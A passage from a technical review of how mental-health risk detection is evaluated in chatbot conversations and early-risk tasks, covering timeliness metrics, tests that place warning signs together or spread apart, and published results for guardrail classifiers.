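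Until 2024, eRisk systems received only the posts of the user they were assessing. In 2025, eRisk began to release full discussion threads, including what other people wrote. Parapar and colleagues note, for example, that a neutral sentence may reveal hopelessness when it answers someone's plea for support. The 2025 training data still consisted of isolated posts, so teams had to prepare for input they had not seen.

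| | Team | F1 | Positive predictive value | Median post or round of correct alarms | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | HIT-SCIR | 0.85 | 77% | 8 | 0.82 |
| 2025 | ELiRF-UPV | 0.79 | 78% | 7 | 0.78 |
| 2026 | HUGETIME | 0.83 | 80% | 9 | 0.81 |
| 2026 | UNED-GELP | 0.82 | 79% | 4 | 0.81 |

The two years had different test users, so the slightly lower top score in 2026 doesn't mean systems got worse. Latency-weighted F1 is close to plain F1 for all four teams. In 2025, 49 of the 50 runs had a speed of at least 0.91, so the score mostly measured accuracy.

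These systems need very few posts to flag a user, but that doesn't show how quickly they would detect a change in someone who had been well until message 7. Someone who had been depressed for years may show it in any eight posts, and the total amount of text already differs between the two groups in eRisk data.

Most systems raise an alarm when a score passes a fixed threshold. For the 2026 task, Chiu instead trained a small neural network to decide when to raise it. The network receives the current probability of depression, the change since the last round, the highest probability so far, the round number and the word count. The system raises an alarm only after the network's output has favoured an alarm for three rounds in a row, so that a single gloomy post can't trigger it.

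The learned rule gained very little overall. In cross-validation on the 2025 data, it lowered ERDE with a deadline of 50 from 0.037 (confidence interval 0.015 to 0.059) to 0.029 (0.012 to 0.046), but the intervals overlap almost entirely. On the official test, ERDE fell from 0.08 to 0.07 and the median alarm came at round 8 instead of 9. Latency-weighted F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.67, and returned to 0.70 only when the system also read other people's posts.

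One reason may be the way Chiu trained the network. It learned to raise the alarm in the first round where the classifier's probability exceeded 0.5, which is close to what a fixed threshold does. Chiu used ERDE only to decide when to stop training. A stopping rule also can't help with users whom the classifier doesn't recognise as depressed. All five versions of Chiu's system missed the same three depressed users, whose probability never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds.

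eRisk has since moved closer to chatbots. Pérez, Parapar and colleagues (2026), in *eRisk 2026*, describe a task in which systems talk to personas played by language models and judge how depressed they are. In the 2025 pilot, clinicians had agreed on a depression score for each of 12 personas, and teams averaged between 7 and 31 messages per conversation. The 2026 edition added scores adjusted for the length of the interview. The team behind *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) averaged 11.5 messages and concluded that it should stop sooner once it was confident about the symptoms. But the personas are as depressed in their first message as in their last. The adjusted scores therefore measure how efficiently a system asks questions, and a guardrail classifier usually can't ask any.

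### Detection delay from onset

If annotators have marked onset, evaluators can measure detection delay, the number of user messages between onset and the classifier's first flag. For the alarm at message 11, the delay is 4, 2 or 0, depending on where onset is marked.

A flag can also come before onset, which gives a negative delay. If evaluators average negative delays with the others, a baseless alarm at message 1 (a delay of −6 with onset at message 7) cancels out a late alarm in another conversation. It is better to count flags before onset as false alarms and to measure the delay to the first flag at or after onset. This suits chat services because a flag there is rarely final, and a service that showed a needless banner at message 3 can still respond at message 11.

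Some tolerance makes sense because onset is uncertain. In the study of five psychologists described earlier, those who disagreed about onset placed it about two turns apart on average. An evaluator might therefore accept flags up to two messages before onset. With onset at message 7, a flag at message 6 would then count as on time, even though a request for a shopping list triggered that flag in the previous section.

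Detection delay means little without the false positive rate, since a classifier that flags every message has a delay of zero. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cognitive decline, compares systems at fixed false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and counts the days from onset to detection. Chat services could also fix the false positive rate, but count messages instead of days. They could report the delay in minutes as well, because four messages may take one user a minute and another an evening.

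### Conversations that end without a flag

An average delay can only include the conversations that the classifier flagged. Take ten invented conversations in which risk becomes visible:

| Conversations | What happens after onset |
|---|---|
| 4 | Flag at onset |
| 2 | The user leaves after 1 more message, without a flag |
| 1 | Flag after 2 messages |
| 1 | Flag after 4 messages |
| 2 | The user leaves after 10 more messages, without a flag |

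Among the six flagged conversations, the median delay is 0, which sounds excellent. It leaves out the four users who never got a response.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study survival and some patients are still alive at the end. They treat these patients as censored, which means that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each case for as long as it was under observation. At each delay, it multiplies the share still unflagged by the proportion of the remaining conversations that get no flag at that point:

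- At onset, 4 of 10 conversations get a flag, which leaves 60% unflagged.
- After 2 messages, 1 of the 4 remaining conversations gets a flag, which leaves 0.60 × 3/4 = 45%.
- After 4 messages, 1 of the 3 remaining conversations gets a flag, which leaves 0.45 × 2/3 = 30%.

The estimated median delay is now 2 messages, because that is where the unflagged share first drops below half. The method also estimates that the classifier flags 70% of risky conversations within 4 messages, although it flagged only 60%. The estimate is higher because Kaplan–Meier assumes that the two users who left after one message would have had the same chance of a later flag as those who stayed.

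That assumption is doubtful in a chat. Someone may leave because they are in distress, or because the chatbot answered badly. Even if the assumption is correct, the 70% describes what would happen if nobody left early. A service that wants to know how many users got a response before they left should use the plain share, 60%, and plot how it grows with each message after onset. *Cogniscope* (2025), an earlier paper on the same project, plots a similar curve for cognitive decline, showing the cumulative share of cases found by each day.

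The same paper reports ERDE values of 0.022 and 0.011 for deadlines of 100 and 200, but it uses a different formula under the same name, 1 − e^(−*d*/*o*) for a detection on day *d* with deadline *o*. Applying that formula to the paper's average delay of 2.3 days gives 0.023 and 0.011. The two scores therefore give almost no information beyond the average delay, and readers can't compare them with ERDE scores from eRisk.

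### Windows and regions

Tsakalidis and colleagues, who studied switches and escalations in mood, wanted to give credit for predictions that are nearly on time. In their example timeline, one model finds the right sequence of mood changes but places them slightly too early or too late. Under ordinary post-by-post scoring, it does no better than a model that gives a much less accurate picture of the user's mood.

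Their window-based scores count a prediction as correct if it falls within *w* posts of a post with the same label, and each prediction can count only once. If onset is the only labelled message in the dinner conversation, the flag at message 11 is correct with a window of at least 4, 2 or 0 messages, depending on which of the three onsets is used. The window extends equally in both directions, so with onset at message 7 and a window of 4, a flag at message 3 for poor sleep scores the same as the flag at message 11. For a guardrail, evaluators could easily define a window that allows more messages on one side than the other, and so specify how early is too early.

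Coverage-based scores compare whole stretches of posts. The overlap between a true stretch and a predicted one is the number of posts they share, divided by the number of posts in at least one of them. For each true stretch, Tsakalidis and colleagues take the best overlap with any predicted stretch, then average these values, giving longer stretches more weight. This average is a counterpart of sensitivity, and the same calculation starting from the predicted stretches gives a counterpart of positive predictive value.

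Suppose that in the dinner conversation the risk lasts from onset to message 12, and the service treats the user as at risk from the alarm onwards. There is then only one stretch of actual risk and one of flagged risk, so both scores are equal.

| Alarm at message | Overlap, onset at 7 | Overlap, onset at 9 | Overlap, onset at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
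| 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Unlike ERDE, this score gives less credit to an alarm that comes too early. But the choice of onset can reverse the ranking. With onset at message 7, the baseless alarm at message 1 scores higher than the alarm at message 11, because it covers the whole risky stretch. With onset at message 9, the alarm at message 11 scores higher. If an evaluator reports only one column, the ranking of the classifiers depends on one clinician's choice of onset.

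On real timelines, coverage can reveal errors that post-by-post scores understate. For escalations, the model given each post alone covered true stretches better than the model given the whole timeline (0.42 against 0.34). But its predicted stretches matched true ones much less well (0.16 against 0.35) because it predicted too many. In the CLPsych 2022 shared task, Tsakalidis and colleagues looked for systems that did well on both window- and coverage-based scores.

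### The price of a late warning

Any single score for timeliness combines a penalty for delay with one for false alarms. In eRisk 2017, the penalty for a false alarm was 0.13, so missing one depressed user counted as much as about eight false alarms. With a deadline of 5 messages, waiting from message 3 to message 6 to flag a depressed user added 0.61, or nearly five false alarms. Nobody derived these penalties from what happens to users. The false-alarm penalty equals the share of depressed users in the test data, so it would have been 0.50 if half the users had been depressed.

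The choice of price can decide which system looks best. Thompson, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection*, trained a model with a penalty for late detection and compared it with systems from a Spanish-language competition on depression. These are three of the systems they list:

| System | F1 | ERDE, deadline 5 | ERDE, deadline 30 | Latency-weighted F1 |
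|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | 0.64 | 0.303 | 0.153 | 0.72 |
| SINAI-SELA | 0.72 | 0.395 | 0.140 | 0.72 |
| Their model, after at least 10 posts | 0.83 | 0.486 | 0.146 | 0.66 |

Each of the three systems is the best on at least one score. The third system never raises an alarm before the tenth post, so with a deadline of five posts, its correct alarms are each penalized about as much as a miss. A system that flagged nobody would have scored 0.456, which is better than the score of the model with the highest F1.

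For a chat service, the right penalties depend on what a flag triggers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations are risky. Classifier A flags 18 of them with an average delay of 1 message and raises 98 false alarms. Classifier B flags 16 with an average delay of 4 messages and raises 10 false alarms. Let the penalty be 1 for a miss and 0.05 for each message of delay.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Total cost of A | Total cost of B |
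|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | 0.01 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Alert to a relative | 0.20 | 22.5 | 9.2 |

A is better for the banner and B for the alert. They are equally good when a false alarm is about a twentieth as harmful as a miss. If each message of delay is three times as harmful, because the users are in more immediate danger, that fraction rises to about a tenth.

Thompson and Errecalde argue that a false alarm raised on almost no evidence may be more serious than a late one about a user who has shown ambiguous signs, and that the late one might even be acceptable as prevention. ERDE and latency-weighted F1 treat the two alike. If evaluators publish the number of misses, the delays and the false alarms separately, and say how much evidence preceded each false alarm, a service can weight them to suit how it responds to warnings.

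## The same warning signs in one message or spread over many

A classifier may miss a risky conversation because the signs in it are weak, or because it fails to connect signs that are several messages apart. Ordinary test sets can't separate these two causes, since conversations with scattered signs also differ from others in topic, wording and length. An evaluator can separate them by creating two versions of one conversation, with the same signs in a single message in one version and spread over several messages in the other. If nothing else differs, any difference in the results is due to placement.

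### Five signs in a chat about everyday tasks

Peart and colleagues ran this comparison on chatbots. They wrote 21 messages in the texting style of a young person. The user wants help answering a friend's invitation, captioning holiday photos, cooking with very little food, working out how much money is left after rent and planning a weekend away. The messages are the same whatever the chatbot replies.

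The team then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse to this script, with each set written at three strengths, for nine scenarios in total. The signs of depression were withdrawal, poor concentration, poor appetite, low motivation and poor sleep. At low strength, the user apologises for being slow after sleeping badly, and at high strength they can't sleep at all. The signs never include a stated crisis, such as a plan to end one's life.

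In one version, all five signs come at the end of message 21. In another, messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 contain one sign each, and a third version has no signs. The team ran every version 30 or 100 times on each of six models, for more than 7,400 conversations in total, and graded the reply to message 21. By then, the model had received all five signs in both of the first two versions.

Three support workers from a community mental health service in London helped to write the signs and the scale for grading replies. Peart and colleagues regard support workers as a close human equivalent of a chatbot in this situation, because they help people with practical tasks and must decide when several small concerns need attention. The scale has five steps:

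1. **No acknowledgement** of the user's distress.
2. **Empathy only**, with no suggestion of what to do.
3. **Gentle signposting**, which suggests that the user might want support.
4. **Firm signposting**, which tells the user to seek support or call a service.
5. **Safeguarding first**, which puts the user's safety before the task.

Two of the support workers independently chose the step they would expect in each scenario, once for each placement. They agreed in 15 of the 18 cases, and the team used the lower step in the other three. Spreading the signs out changed only one answer. For the strongest signs of depression, one worker then expected firm signposting instead of safeguarding first.

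This supports giving both versions of a conversation the same label. But the support workers had helped write the signs and knew what to look for. Someone reading the 21 messages for the first time might miss some of the signs.

### How reliable the grades are

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each reply using only that reply and message 21. It answered four yes-or-no questions, one for each grade above the lowest, and had to quote the words that justified each "yes". The highest "yes" set the grade. A reply that completed the task before urging the user to see a doctor counted as firm signposting.

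The paper's first author graded 80 of the replies without seeing the user's message or knowing the placement. The author's grades agreed very closely with Claude's, with a weighted kappa of 0.93, a measure that treats one-step disagreements as minor. Claude could often have guessed the placement, because a message with five signs looks different from a message with one, but the author's blind check makes a large bias from this unlikely.

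The check shows that Claude applied the scale much as one of its designers would. No support workers graded the replies, so we don't know whether support workers would have accepted the same ones. The scale measures only how strongly a chatbot responded, so a clumsy reply can get the same grade as a tactful one.

### Results for six models

The table shows how often each model met the support workers' standard, and how often it gave at least gentle signposting.

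| Model | Met standard, signs together | Met standard, signs spread | At least gentle, signs together | At least gentle, signs spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

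All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the standard in only 3% of conversations but suggested support in 71%, so failing the standard didn't always mean missing the signs. It rarely met the standard because the support workers expected more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. The share of replies that didn't acknowledge the signs at all comes closer to measuring how often a model missed them. That share rose from 1% with the signs together to 57% with them spread out for Grok 4.3, and from 5% to 22% for Llama 4 Maverick.

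Peart and colleagues measured the effect of placement with Cliff's delta. Delta is the probability that a random reply to the signs in one message is stronger than a random reply to the signs spread over many, minus the probability that it is weaker. It was 0.75 for Grok 4.3, 0.61 for GPT-5.5, 0.35 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 was therefore the least affected by placement, although Opus 5 met the standard much more often in both versions. Opus 5 put safeguarding first in 92% of conversations with the signs together and 56% with them spread out, but many of its weaker replies still met the standard. A model that never responded to distress would have a delta of zero, so a small delta is a good result only if the model also responds well.

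In the main experiment, the team had lightly edited the combined message to read naturally, and some edits made the distress more obvious, such as an opening remark that the user was "a mess". They repeated the experiment with the five signs copied word for word. The effect remained in all six models, though delta fell to 0.66 for Grok 4.3 and 0.52 for GPT-5.5. The four weaker models now met the standard in 31% to 51% of conversations with the signs together and 3% to 7% with them spread out.

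Wording therefore explains little of the gap, but grading only the last reply may explain some of it. A model that urged the user to see a doctor at message 16 but only planned the weekend at message 21 would count as failing. Some models did react early, and one declined to help with the trip because of strong signs in message 1. Grading the replies to all five signs would show how often models reacted early.

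The two versions also differ in how far back the signs are. All five are in the message the model is answering when they are together, but four are 5 to 20 messages back when they are spread out. A model could fail on the spread-out version because it gives little weight to old messages, or because it doesn't combine signs that it still takes into account. A version with all five signs in message 1 would help separate these explanations. If the model also ignored those signs when answering message 21, distance alone could explain the failure.

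The evidence is also narrower than the number of conversations suggests, because all 7,400 come from nine scenarios and one script, in the voice of one user. Repeating the same text shows how consistently a model responds to it, but not how much the results would vary between users.

### The same messages sent in three ways

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, concentrated on suicide risk. They wrote eight scripts of five messages each, in which a user moves from general distress to acute risk. Four more scripts describe severe distress without suicidal thoughts. The team sent the messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, in three formats:

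- **Separate:** each message goes into a new chat on its own.
- **Combined:** each new chat contains all the user's messages so far in a single prompt.
- **Conversation:** the user sends the five messages one after another in the same chat.

Three experts decided in advance by which message the chatbot should direct the user to suitable help outside the chat. Two trained raters then judged the replies, agreeing on whether the help was appropriate with a weighted kappa of 0.87. Eight scripts and three chatbots gave 24 results for each format.

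| Format | Appropriate help in time | By message 3 | By message 4 | By message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10 of 24 (41.7%) | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Combined | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| Conversation | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 1 | 10 | 13 |

The chatbot did far better with the combined prompt than in the conversation, but whether the warning signs were together or spread out wasn't the only difference. The combined prompt also told the chatbot to consider all the information provided, and the conversation included the chatbot's earlier replies. Liu and colleagues say that their design can't separate these influences.

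The average also combines very different results from the chatbots. Doubao succeeded on seven fewer of the eight scripts in conversation than in the combined format, and Gemini on three fewer, while ChatGPT succeeded on one more. Without Doubao, the combined format would have been ahead by only two results out of 16.

Some of the gain may have come from the combined prompt making the chatbots more likely to identify suicide risk in any script. On the scripts without suicidal thoughts, they wrongly identified suicide risk in 13 of 60 replies in the combined format, 11 in the conversation and 7 in the separate format. These differences could be due to chance, but their direction is consistent with this explanation.

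The comparison between the conversation and the separate messages matters more for guardrails. In a conversation, the chatbots had access to everything the user had said, yet they gave timely help only two more times than when they saw each message alone. By message 3, which contains the first clinically meaningful sign, they had given appropriate help in just one case in either format.

In Liu and colleagues' test, ChatGPT did no worse in a conversation than with a single message, while GPT-5.5 fell from 59% to 3% in Peart and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the consumer app. Their user also talks only about distress, with no other topic such as weekend plans, and ends at acute risk. Either difference could explain the better result, but eight scripts are too few to tell.

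### Long conversations

Peart and colleagues' two versions both have 21 user messages, so their results concern how the warning signs are spread, not how long the conversation is. Other experiments vary the length, but their results conflict on its effect.

In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. The statements came after 0 to 200 speaker turns. The team gave 49 language models and eight clinicians the same yes-or-no classification task.

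The models' F1 scores fell in every model family as the statement came later in the conversation, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, so an evaluator might score a model against labels from people who perform worse than it does.

In further tests with up to 1,500 turns, the content of the earlier conversation mattered, and length alone did not explain the decline. Performance fell most when the context was adversarial. When Kalinich and colleagues repeated the instructions, the models recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance on therapy transcripts, but only 38% in an adversarial context. Much of the decline on therapy transcripts may therefore have occurred because the models stopped applying their original instructions. A guardrail classifier that receives its instructions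 again with every message might avoid some of this decline. However, the experiment doesn't show whether models can combine weak warning signs, because each test concerned a single statement.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* found that chatbots' behaviour got worse within ten turns. Its method, SIM-VAIL, uses a language model to play users who each have one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a harmful belief confirmed. Another model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots.

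On average, the ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated users portrayed mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, and others recovered after a bad start. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and adapted their messages to the chatbot's replies, so later replies may have been worse because the users were pushing harder rather than because the conversation was longer.

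The individual ratings are noisy too. Their correlation with individual clinicians' ratings was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The ratings are good enough to find a trend over thousands of replies, but a poor basis for judging a single reply.

A second SIM-VAIL experiment is closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers replaced the first reply rated 7 or higher in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, so earlier replies can affect later ones. This matters for Peart and colleagues' comparison because they fixed the user's side but let each model write its own replies, so the model's side of the history could differ between the two placements.

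A conversation can also get longer because the user discloses more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message introduced one of seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, in an order that differed between the five clients. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the user to continue talking about them. Varying the order makes it less likely that one particular risk factor caused this. But every new risk factor also made the conversation longer, so the change could be due to the accumulated risk factors, the length of the conversation, or both.

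### What a weak reply says about detection

Kalinich and colleagues tested detection directly. The other studies graded chatbots' replies rather than classifiers' flags, and a chatbot may detect a warning sign without mentioning it in its reply.

Peart and colleagues suggest one possible reason for this. Under OpenAI's published rules, a model must never override what the user or developer has asked for. A model that follows this rule may stick to the weekend plans even if it has recognised the distress. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should share information a user would want, even without a request. The data can't show whether these rules caused the difference between the models.

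To test this, Peart and colleagues propose running the same model with two instructions, one to attend to the user's wellbeing and one to help only with what the user asks. If the first instruction led to much stronger replies than the second to warning signs spread over many messages, the model must already have been able to recognise at least some of those signs.

Judd and colleagues' result shows that a single measure of replies can mislead. According to Peart and colleagues' summary, the model became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures. An evaluator who counted only invitations to continue talking would conclude that the model was getting worse at noticing risk, while one who counted acknowledgements would conclude that it was getting better.

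The 3% for GPT-5.5 and the 87% for Claude Opus 5 therefore don't estimate how many risky conversations a guardrail classifier would catch. Peart and colleagues also tested the models with reasoning turned off and without the system prompts, memory and safety classifiers of the consumer products. A separate classifier might have flagged conversations in which the chatbot said nothing about the risk.

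### A placement test for classifiers

The design transfers easily to classifiers, and some of its problems disappear because a classifier doesn't take part in the conversation. An evaluator can give it finished transcripts, and every version can use the chatbot's replies from the version without warning signs. Otherwise, a reply such as "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly" would repeat a sign and make it easier to detect.

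Suppose an evaluator writes 200 conversations on different topics and prepares four versions of each. One has all the warning signs in a single message, one has the same signs spread over several messages, one has mild remarks in place of the spread-out signs, and one has neither signs nor mild remarks. The mild remarks could mention one late night or a skipped lunch, and together they should not suggest anything worrying. The classifier reads every version with the conversation history, then rereads the spread-out version with each message on its own. The table shows invented results for two classifiers. A conversation counts as flagged if the classifier flags any of its messages.

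| Version | Input for each verdict | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs together | Message and history | 75% | 75% |
| Signs spread | Message and history | 30% | 70% |
| Signs spread | Message alone | 28% | 28% |
| Mild remarks spread | Message and history | 4% | 45% |
| No signs | Message and history | 3% | 4% |

Classifier A does well when the signs are in one message, but when they are spread out, having the earlier messages hardly helps. It flags 30% of the conversations with spread-out signs when it has the earlier messages and 28% when it doesn't. It misses the rest because no single message reaches the threshold and A doesn't add up the signs across messages.

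B flags almost as many conversations when the signs are spread out as when they appear together, but it also flags 45% of the conversations with mild remarks. It has learned to count complaints, and can't distinguish a worrying pattern from an ordinary bad week. Without the mild version, B would look clearly better than A. Peart and colleagues recommend including mild conversations like these in future chatbot tests for the same reason.

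Counting a flag at any message avoids penalising a classifier for flagging early. It also gives the classifier five chances to detect a sign when the signs are spread out and only one when they are together, so a drop like A's probably understates how much spreading the signs reduces detection. The evaluator should also report which message triggered the first flag.

Both versions come from the same conversation, so the evaluator can compare them pair by pair. If A flags 95 conversations only when the signs are together and 5 only when they are spread out, those 100 pairs show the effect of placement. The pairs in which A gives both versions the same verdict show no difference. Many classifiers always return the same score for the same text, so repeating one script 100 times would add no information. The evaluator needs many scripts that vary in topic and writing style.

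Some of the scripts should also vary the order of the signs and the number of messages between them. If A detects signs that are two messages apart but not ten, a longer input or a running summary of earlier signs might help. If it misses them at both distances, it probably needs training examples in which the signs are risky only in combination.

Clinicians who did not write the signs should label the versions, and no clinician should see two versions of the same conversation. If they consistently rate the risk lower when the signs are spread out, the two versions need different labels, and a classifier that flags the spread-out version less often may be right.

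## Tests of guardrail classifiers on role-played, simulated and real conversations

Researchers have tested guardrail classifiers for mental health on single messages, conversations in which clinicians played the user, conversations between language models, and conversations from a live app. The organisation that built the classifier usually ran the test. The scores are high, but they depend on how common risk was in the test data and how thoroughly the testers looked for missed cases.

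### Single messages

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter built by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. The filter is a GPT model with a specially written prompt. It checks one message at a time for eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, psychosis, abuse and eating disorders.

The team used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them about a crisis, and two clinicians labelled them. A second test used 794 human-written messages from the suicide and self-harm part of Nvidia's public Aegis dataset. After clinicians changed 55 of the original labels, half of these messages were labelled as crises. The team ran two general-purpose classifiers, from OpenAI and Nvidia, on the same messages.

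| Classifier | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, Aegis | Specificity, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99% | 99% | 98% | 86% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 42% | 99.9% | 88% | 90% |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | 76% | 76% | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's model seems to miss most crises in the first test and few in the second, probably mainly because Verily's messages include kinds of crisis that OpenAI's categories don't cover. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the kind of crisis. The 42% therefore reflects a mismatch of definitions more than the model's ability to detect suicide risk. Nvidia's model has a different advantage, because its training data included messages from Aegis.

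The specificity of Verily's filter fell from 99% in the first test to 86% in the second. The safe messages in the first test were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 2% of messages were crises, 72% of the filter's flags would be correct at the specificity from the first test, but only 12% would be correct at the specificity from the second.

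About 91% of the crisis messages in Verily's set state the risk explicitly, and neither test includes conversation history with its messages. The results therefore support claims about detecting clear disclosures in a single message, but not about detecting risk that builds over a conversation.

### MindGuard and psychologists in the role of patients

Sword Health built MindGuard and its test set, which consists of conversations rather than single messages. Ten psychologists played seven types of patient, such as a young professional or a parent whose children have left home, and produced low-risk and high-risk conversations for each type. They chatted with a therapy chatbot for 25 minutes at a time and wrote at least ten messages each time. Three other psychologists labelled each message before seeing the chatbot's reply to it.

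The table shows how Farinhas and colleagues ranked MindGuard and several general-purpose classifiers. The last two columns give each classifier's false positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe messages.

| Classifier | Area under the ROC curve | False positives at 90% sensitivity | False positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
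| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting (Alibaba) | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.934 | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

Sword Health made MindGuard by training Qwen3Guard further on 5,812 messages from simulated conversations. At 90% sensitivity, this training cut the larger model's false positive rate from 15.0% to 3.1%. Part of the gain may come from learning Sword Health's definition of risk, which Qwen3Guard was never given. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard were given the definition only in a prompt.

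The differences at the top of the table are based on very little data. The test set has about 42 unsafe messages, of which only about 20 concern self-harm and the rest concern harm to others. Catching 38 of the 42 gives 90% sensitivity, and catching 40 gives 95%. For the larger MindGuard model, catching those two extra messages raises false flags from about 34 to 59, out of 1,092 safe messages.

Each unsafe message accounts for up to 1/42 of the area under the curve. If one of them goes from ranking above all the safe messages to ranking above only half of them, the area falls by 0.5/42, or 0.012, which is the entire gap between MindGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B. The gap between MindGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 1B is far too large to explain this way.

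If the messages are independent, a sensitivity of 38 out of 42 (90%) has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 96%. But the 42 messages come from only 17 conversations. In the worst case, where all the unsafe messages in a conversation are equally easy or hard to catch, the test has 17 independent cases, and the interval widens to between 68% and 97%.

The false positive rates are also uncertain, although they come from more than a thousand safe messages. The threshold for 90% sensitivity is the score of the 38th-ranked unsafe message, so changing one label can move it. Farinhas and colleagues also set each threshold using the test labels. A service has to fix its threshold in advance, so its actual sensitivity may be above or below 90%.

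Another test measured whether the flags improve a chatbot's behaviour. A language model played users who began with everyday stress and revealed a crisis at a set point, following 145 scripts five times each. When the classifier flagged a message, the chatbot received an instruction to respond to the crisis. Without a classifier, a chatbot based on the Chinese model GLM-4.6 continued as normal in 25.1% of the conversations. The share fell to 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model and to about 14% with gpt-oss-safeguard 120B.

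GLM-4.6 judged these results, and it had also simulated the patients and labelled the messages in MindGuard's training data. This may have given MindGuard an advantage, because it had learned GLM-4.6's criteria for a crisis.

### A classifier with a reasoning check

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* tests a larger system, also from Sword Health. Nine of the paper's ten authors work for the company, and the tenth received a fee as a scientific adviser. The system's classifier resembles MindGuard, and GPT-5-chat runs the reasoning check on the classifier's flags. If GPT-5-chat confirms a flag, the chatbot receives instructions for responding to that kind of risk.

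GPT-5-chat also helped create the test data. It turned Reddit posts from CRADLE Bench into 200 user profiles, split about equally among safe users, users at risk of self-harm and users who might harm others. A language model then played these users in conversations with two chatbots, and psychologists labelled the resulting 662 conversations.

The system's sensitivity for whole conversations was 92% (confidence interval 88% to 95%) and its specificity was 85% (78% to 91%). It almost never reported self-harm in a conversation that had none, so nearly all its false flags were for harm to others. A service that acted only on the self-harm verdict would raise far fewer false alarms than the 85% specificity implies.

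Of the 662 conversations, 499 (75%) count as risky. At the reported rates, a sample with this mix would produce about 459 correct flags and 24 false ones, so 95% of the flags would be correct. If risk were as rare as OpenAI estimates, less than 1% would be correct, as calculated in an earlier section.

The share of risky conversations is high partly because of the profiles and partly because a conversation counts as risky if even one psychologist flags it. Only about two thirds of the profiles were meant to be risky, so the psychologists probably found risk in some conversations that were meant to be safe.

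The rule also affects the scores. Suppose that 40 of the 499 risky conversations were each flagged by only one psychologist, and that the system flagged 20 of them. Under a majority rule, all 40 would count as safe.

| Rule | Risky conversations | Sensitivity | Safe conversations | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any psychologist | 499 | 92% | 163 | 85% |
| Majority | 459 | 96% | 203 | 78% |

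In this example, the any-annotator rule makes the system look worse at finding risk and better at not flagging safe conversations. This is because the safe group now contains only conversations in which no psychologist saw risk, and these are the easiest to recognise as safe.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow because the 662 conversations are not independent. Several come from each profile, and the researchers created pairs, one with the safety system and one without, that were identical up to the first confirmed flag.

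The classifier first flagged risk an average of 1.9 turns after the first psychologist did, and the median difference was zero. If no flags came early, at least half were on time and the rest were late by an average of at least 3.8 turns. The delay is longest when measured from the first psychologist to see risk, and would be shorter if measured from the turn at which a majority saw it, but the average excludes conversations in which the classifier missed the risk.

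The psychologists also rated the chatbots' replies in risky conversations, without knowing whether the safety system was on. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond with the right level of urgency and suitable resources.

| Chatbot | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28% | 88% |

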